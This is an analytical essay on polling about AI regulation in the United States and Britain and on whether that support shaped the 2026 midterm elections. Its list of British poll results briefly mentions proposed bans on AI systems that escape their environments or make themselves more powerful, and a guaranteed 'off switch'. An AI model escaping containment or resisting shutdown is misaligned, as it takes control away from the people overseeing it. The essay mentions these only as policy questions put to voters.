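Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens whether AI should be more or less regulated overall. Of these, 48% wanted much more regulation and 27% wanted somewhat more. Another 9% wanted no change, 4% wanted less and 11% were not sure.

Other pollsters got similar results when they asked about the government's record. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. It found that 65% said the government had done "too little", and that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

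These questions don't mention any drawback of regulation. In August 2026 Rutgers University asked people to choose between regulating AI strictly because of its potential risks and regulating it minimally to promote innovation. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. That is a comfortable lead, but far smaller than the gap in YouGov's poll, where 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. Some of the difference is due to the word "strictly", which is stronger than "somewhat more regulated". The mention of innovation may account for some of the rest, since it gives people a reason to hesitate.

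Immediately after its general question, YouGov asked whether people would support "the federal government blocking states" from making their own AI laws, a real dispute in American politics. More people were opposed (40%, including 23% strongly) than in favor (31%, including 13% strongly), and 30% were not sure. The 9-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce, since its margin of error is roughly 6 points after allowing for weighting.

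In the sample, 75% wanted more regulation, but only 40% opposed the block. At least 35% of the sample, or nearly half of those who wanted more regulation, therefore either supported the block or were not sure about it. Some of them may have had a good reason, such as preferring one strong national law to fifty different ones. Some opponents of the block may have cared about states' rights and not about AI at all.

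The rise in "not sure" answers from 11% to 30% is the more telling result. People can answer the general question with only a feeling about whether rules should be tighter or looser. The question about the states requires some idea of who regulates AI now and what would happen if Congress or the president stepped in, and many people evidently had none. The general question is therefore good evidence that Americans lean toward regulation, but not that they would side with its supporters in a dispute over a particular bill. The wording also matters, because "blocking" sounds negative and a question about a single national standard might have drawn more support for the same policy.

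### Laws and bans in Britain

British polls have gone further into particular laws. For Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults on 16–17 January 2025. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, published the results in the magazine TIME:

- 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.
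- 75% wanted laws to prohibit AI systems that can escape their environments.
- 74% supported a Labour Party promise to write the country's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, into law and give it the power to act as a regulator.
- 63% agreed with prohibiting AI systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful.
- 60% were in favor of outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models.

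Support falls as the proposals sound more like bans, but the most popular one, a requirement to prove that AI is safe (87% support), could be as strict as the least popular. Control AI's director, Andrea Miotti, argues that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe." If no one can yet prove this, the requirement would keep the most advanced systems off the market, much as a ban would. The 27-point gap between the two proposals probably reflects how reasonable it sounds to require proof of safety, which people also expect of medicines and aircraft.

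Control AI chose the topics and released the results alongside a statement from 16 lawmakers calling for new AI laws. If an opponent of regulation had asked whether Britain should ban systems that other countries would keep building, support for the ban would probably have been below 60%. But it seems unlikely that different questions would have reduced support for some kind of safety law from 87% to a minority.

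A later YouGov poll, *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), asked 4,668 British adults on 19 February which of several views came closest to their own. The answers split 79%, 8% and 13%, which shows wide agreement, but without the wording of those views it is unclear what people agreed on.

### Confidence in government as a regulator

Many people who want governments to regulate AI doubt that governments can do it well. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that in late 2023 only 14% of Britons were confident that current and future British governments could regulate AI effectively. The figure was 17% among Conservative voters and 13% among Labour voters. Even among the Britons most optimistic about AI's impact, 58% lacked this confidence. Similarly few Britons, 18%, expected technology companies to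 develop AI responsibly.

Most Americans also doubt that government policy will ensure that people use AI appropriately. In a YouGov poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May 2026, reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds thought it certainly or probably would not. In the Fox News polls, 39% were confident in 2023 that the federal government can regulate AI properly, compared with 36% in 2026, a difference small enough to be chance.

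These doubts don't necessarily make people less supportive of regulation. Someone may expect government policy to fail because the current administration doesn't want to regulate. In the CBS News poll, majorities of Democrats and independents were doubtful while Republicans were divided, which would make sense if many respondents had the president in mind. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans on the issue. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither party.

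The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that people distinguish between politicians and regulators. Respondents' top three choices for who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. The companies building the technology came fourth.

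## Do the polls show a latent demand for regulation?

A policy can be popular for years without winning or losing anyone an election. An opinion's effect on votes depends on the issue's salience, or how much it matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Someone who wants strict AI laws and lower food prices will probably choose the candidate who seems better on prices if prices matter more to them. Advocates of regulation believe the polls show a latent demand for it, meaning support that exists but does not yet put pressure on politicians. Skeptics think people tell pollsters they favor regulation, then vote based on other issues. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them directly, but there is little sign that concern about AI safety decided any race for Congress.

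### The advocates' argument

Advocates argue that when three-quarters of Americans want more regulation, many supporters of both parties must be among them. Pollsters with different panels and different questions also keep getting similar results, so one skewed sample or one loaded question can't explain them. Advocates conclude that the demand is real, that politicians have been slow to notice it, and that those who act on it will gain votes. Opinion polls alone can't establish the last claim, which is a prediction about elections.

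The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* made this argument as early as August 2023, saying that policymakers had to legislate to avoid being "behind the curve or out of touch with Americans." In the YouGov poll behind that statement, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person can agree with that without favoring any particular law, so the result gave lawmakers little idea of what to pass.

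The institute's later polls are more specific. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal safety review of advanced AI models before release, after telling them that opponents feared red tape and slower innovation. Even so, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports 65% support and 19% opposition, with almost no difference between Democrats (64% support) and Republicans (66%). Between 82% and 86% agreed with some statements that the institute presented without a counterargument, such as that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The proposals differ, so the missing counterarguments may not explain the whole gap of about 20 points.

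In Britain, *UK Compass* goes further, describing public opinion as a "settled consensus waiting for the policy to catch up." Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights conducted the survey in December 2025. YouGov collected the data, and the effective sample after weighting was 2,774 adults. Stronger laws to make AI safe were the choice of 85%, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Respondents also had to choose between pairs of defensible positions, which is a harder test than agreeing with a single statement. In one pair, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% trusted the leading companies to manage safety voluntarily.

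It also reports that supporters of regulation are more likely to vote than other people, and that voters who have left the governing Labour Party since 2024 are more concerned about AI than those who have stayed. Neither finding shows that AI affects anyone's vote. In the same survey, 78% of people aged 55 and over were concerned about AI, compared with 63% of those aged 18 to 24, and older Britons are more likely to vote anyway. The group that leaned most toward Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, consisted mainly of older people who had rarely used AI and seldom thought about it, so their move to Reform probably has other causes.

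### The skeptics' argument

People can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still not treat it as a political priority. Jain reports that in The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Of all the voters polled, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

These figures also show that the belief is only weakly connected to political priorities. Subtracting 25% from 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27), compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else (about 4 out of 73). Rounding makes these estimates rough, but at most about one in nine people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues. The share would probably be much higher if those answers reflected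 firm expectations of disaster.

British polls suggest a similar gap between fear and priorities. Despite a great deal of news coverage, the share of Britons whose first thought about AI was its apocalyptic potential barely changed between the spring of 2023 and that autumn, when the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. YouGov put the share at 18% in the autumn, while 50% thought first of everyday matters.

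*UK Compass* acknowledges that AI is "effectively non-existent" when voters name the issues that matter most to them. The cost of living (29%), immigration (23%), the National Health Service (17%) and jobs (11%) came far ahead. ONS (2026), a survey by the official statistics agency, used a random sample and let people select as many important issues as they liked. In June 2026, 88% selected the cost of living and 53% selected climate change and the environment. AI was not among the eight most common answers, although the agency may not have offered it as an option.

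Skeptics also doubt that people know enough about AI to have firm views on it. In autumn 2023, only 7% of Britons told YouGov they had a great deal of understanding of what AI is, and about half said they had little or none. *UK Compass* found that by December 2025, 71% described themselves as somewhat or very familiar with AI. Part of that difference may come from how the questions were worded, because it is easier to be familiar with something than to understand it.

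Survey respondents can also support strict rules without having to pay for enforcement, lose a useful product or vote for a candidate they otherwise dislike. Their support can therefore depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the choice was between the same ban and mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. These preferences are consistent, but an advocate of a ban who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how many voters wanted one.

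Climate change offers a precedent. In an international survey that the BBC covered in 2021, over half of young people said that humanity was doomed, yet green parties lost seats in the European Parliament three years later. The comparison is imperfect because many other parties also have climate policies, so people who care about the climate can vote for them instead. But it does show that people can believe humanity is doomed without moving in large numbers to the party most closely associated with the issue.

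### Can salience change?

Advocates can accept these figures and reply that low salience is temporary. Jain compares AI with abortion. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion since 1973. Jain argues that polls had already shown that ending Roe was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. On this view, a serious AI accident or a wave of layoffs could turn a mild preference for regulation into a reason to vote.

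The Argument's own poll provides some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Opinion on data centers has also hardened quickly, from an even split in September 2025 to outright opposition within a year, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Voters seem to expect something similar for AI in general, since 74% told the AI Policy Institute in June 2026 that AI would become a more important political issue.

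The abortion comparison has limits, though. Overturning Roe removed an existing right, and people already knew which party supported that right. An AI disaster might not lead voters to favor any one policy. Voters who lost their jobs could demand income support instead of safety tests, and The Argument found that they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. We also can't tell from the comparison whether or when such an event will happen. Jain is also cautious, saying that "anyone who 'knows' the political implications is lying, honestly".

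*UK Compass* argues instead that voters already care about AI as part of other issues. In its focus groups, people connected AI with insurance premiums, rejected job applications and automated telephone lines at the doctor's. If so, a survey that lists AI separately from jobs and the cost of living will understate its importance. This is plausible for jobs. The share of adults who considered employment an important national issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, according to the ONS, and almost half of those under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk.

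But the argument is too broad if any vote about prices or jobs counts as a vote about AI. A person angry about an insurance premium may want cheaper insurance and have no opinion on how laboratories should test their most powerful models. The demand that *UK Compass* describes is real, but much of it is for protection from companies' everyday uses of AI, which a law against extinction risk would do little to provide.

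### The evidence from the midterms

The two readings predict different election results. If the demand for regulation is latent but strong, voters should approve restrictions on the ballot, and candidates who champion regulation should do better than others from their party in similar seats. If the opinions are shallow, people should vote for their usual party whatever they think of AI, and restrictions should lose support once they become a practical choice with local drawbacks.

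Ballot measures confirmed the advocates' prediction. On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures affecting data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI depends on. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it, according to Mills (2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Only Harwood, North Dakota, voted the other way. Local groups are most likely to put a measure on the ballot where a project has already angered people, so these places may not be typical. Even so, voters were willing to turn away construction and the money it brings, which answering a poll doesn't require.

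However, voters rejected data centers mostly for local reasons. In an August 2026 survey by University of Massachusetts researchers, 65% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) identifies higher electricity prices as voters' main concern. Some of this anger may come from wider unease about AI, but the ballot measures don't show how much.

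A ballot measure also avoids the problem of salience, because voters can block a data center without giving up anything else they want. A vote for Congress has to cover every issue at once, so the congressional results are a better test of whether politicians gain from supporting AI regulation.

Democrats won both houses, and advocates of regulation quickly claimed a mandate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, a political network that supports AI safety laws and has received $40 million from Anthropic, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The technology journalist Casey Newton also saw a mandate to rein in the leading AI laboratories. But *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) notes that voters in exit polls were fed up with high prices, the conflict with Iran and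 corruption.

The exit polls nonetheless provide the advocates' best figure. In them, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, which seems to contradict every poll that asked people to name their top issues.

| Poll (2026) | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June | AI is one of their two top issues | 6% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers are the country's most important issue | 3% |
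| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
| Exit polls, November | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

The difference in question format explains most of the contradiction. In the exit polls, voters could call several issues major, while the other polls made them choose. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more exit-poll voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which favors regulation, but still consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. Accounts of the exit polls also differ over whether the question was about "AI and data centers" or only "AI data centers". With the narrower wording, the 56% would not be evidence that people voted on AI safety.

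Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal produced the 1% figure, is the clearest skeptic among the pollsters. Buchanan told a *Newsweek* event that AI was "literally the bottom option". But Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. The question presupposes a crackdown, so it is a poor measure of how many people want one. The result still fits the idea of latent demand, because voters who had not been thinking about AI when they voted had a view on what the winners should do about it.

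Party loyalty influenced votes more than opinions about AI did. Most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area and voted for Republican candidates anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists nine candidates supported by the Public First network. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had won many votes, more of these Republicans might have won despite the Democratic wave.

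In one Florida district, Leading the Future, a network that investors and OpenAI's president have funded to oppose state AI laws, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. He beat the Republican, Scott Singer, whom Public First backed. Party mattered more than the source of the AI money in that race, though a single race can't prove much. But in California, the Democrat Jimmy Gomez lost after Guardrails Alliance, a group hostile to AI-industry money, campaigned against him, and a national swing to the Democrats can't explain his loss.

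Other apparent evidence for an AI effect is weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters", but that means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept similar seats. A more basic problem is that, by the same ratings, the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress had similar positions on AI safety and differed clearly only on data centers. Many voters who cared about safety therefore had no obvious way to vote for it, so the lack of an effect in November doesn't prove that they were indifferent.

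The same was true of the year's most prominent AI contest, a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future made Alex Bores its top target, and Bores lost by a few thousand votes. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that a rival, Lasher, had co-sponsored the state's AI safety bill and supported a pause on building data centers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says a backlash against the network's spending lifted Bores from single digits in the polls. If he is right, that is evidence of anger at the industry's money, and such anger is easier to arouse than interest in a safety bill.

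Campaign professionals disagreed about whether any of this would win votes. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). But most of the advertising that AI political groups paid for did not mention AI and focused on healthcare, the cost of living and corruption, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*. These groups would presumably have talked about AI if they thought it would win votes. Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to gain. Another possibility is that Democrats used the message more in difficult districts.

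Politicians can respond to an issue without proof that it decides elections. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, and only Shapiro won. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, took their shifts as a sign of public pressure but told the *Newsweek* event that he had not seen their internal polling. The journalist Shakeel Hashim writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not decide most people's votes, but that strong AI legislation is much more likely because of how they voted.
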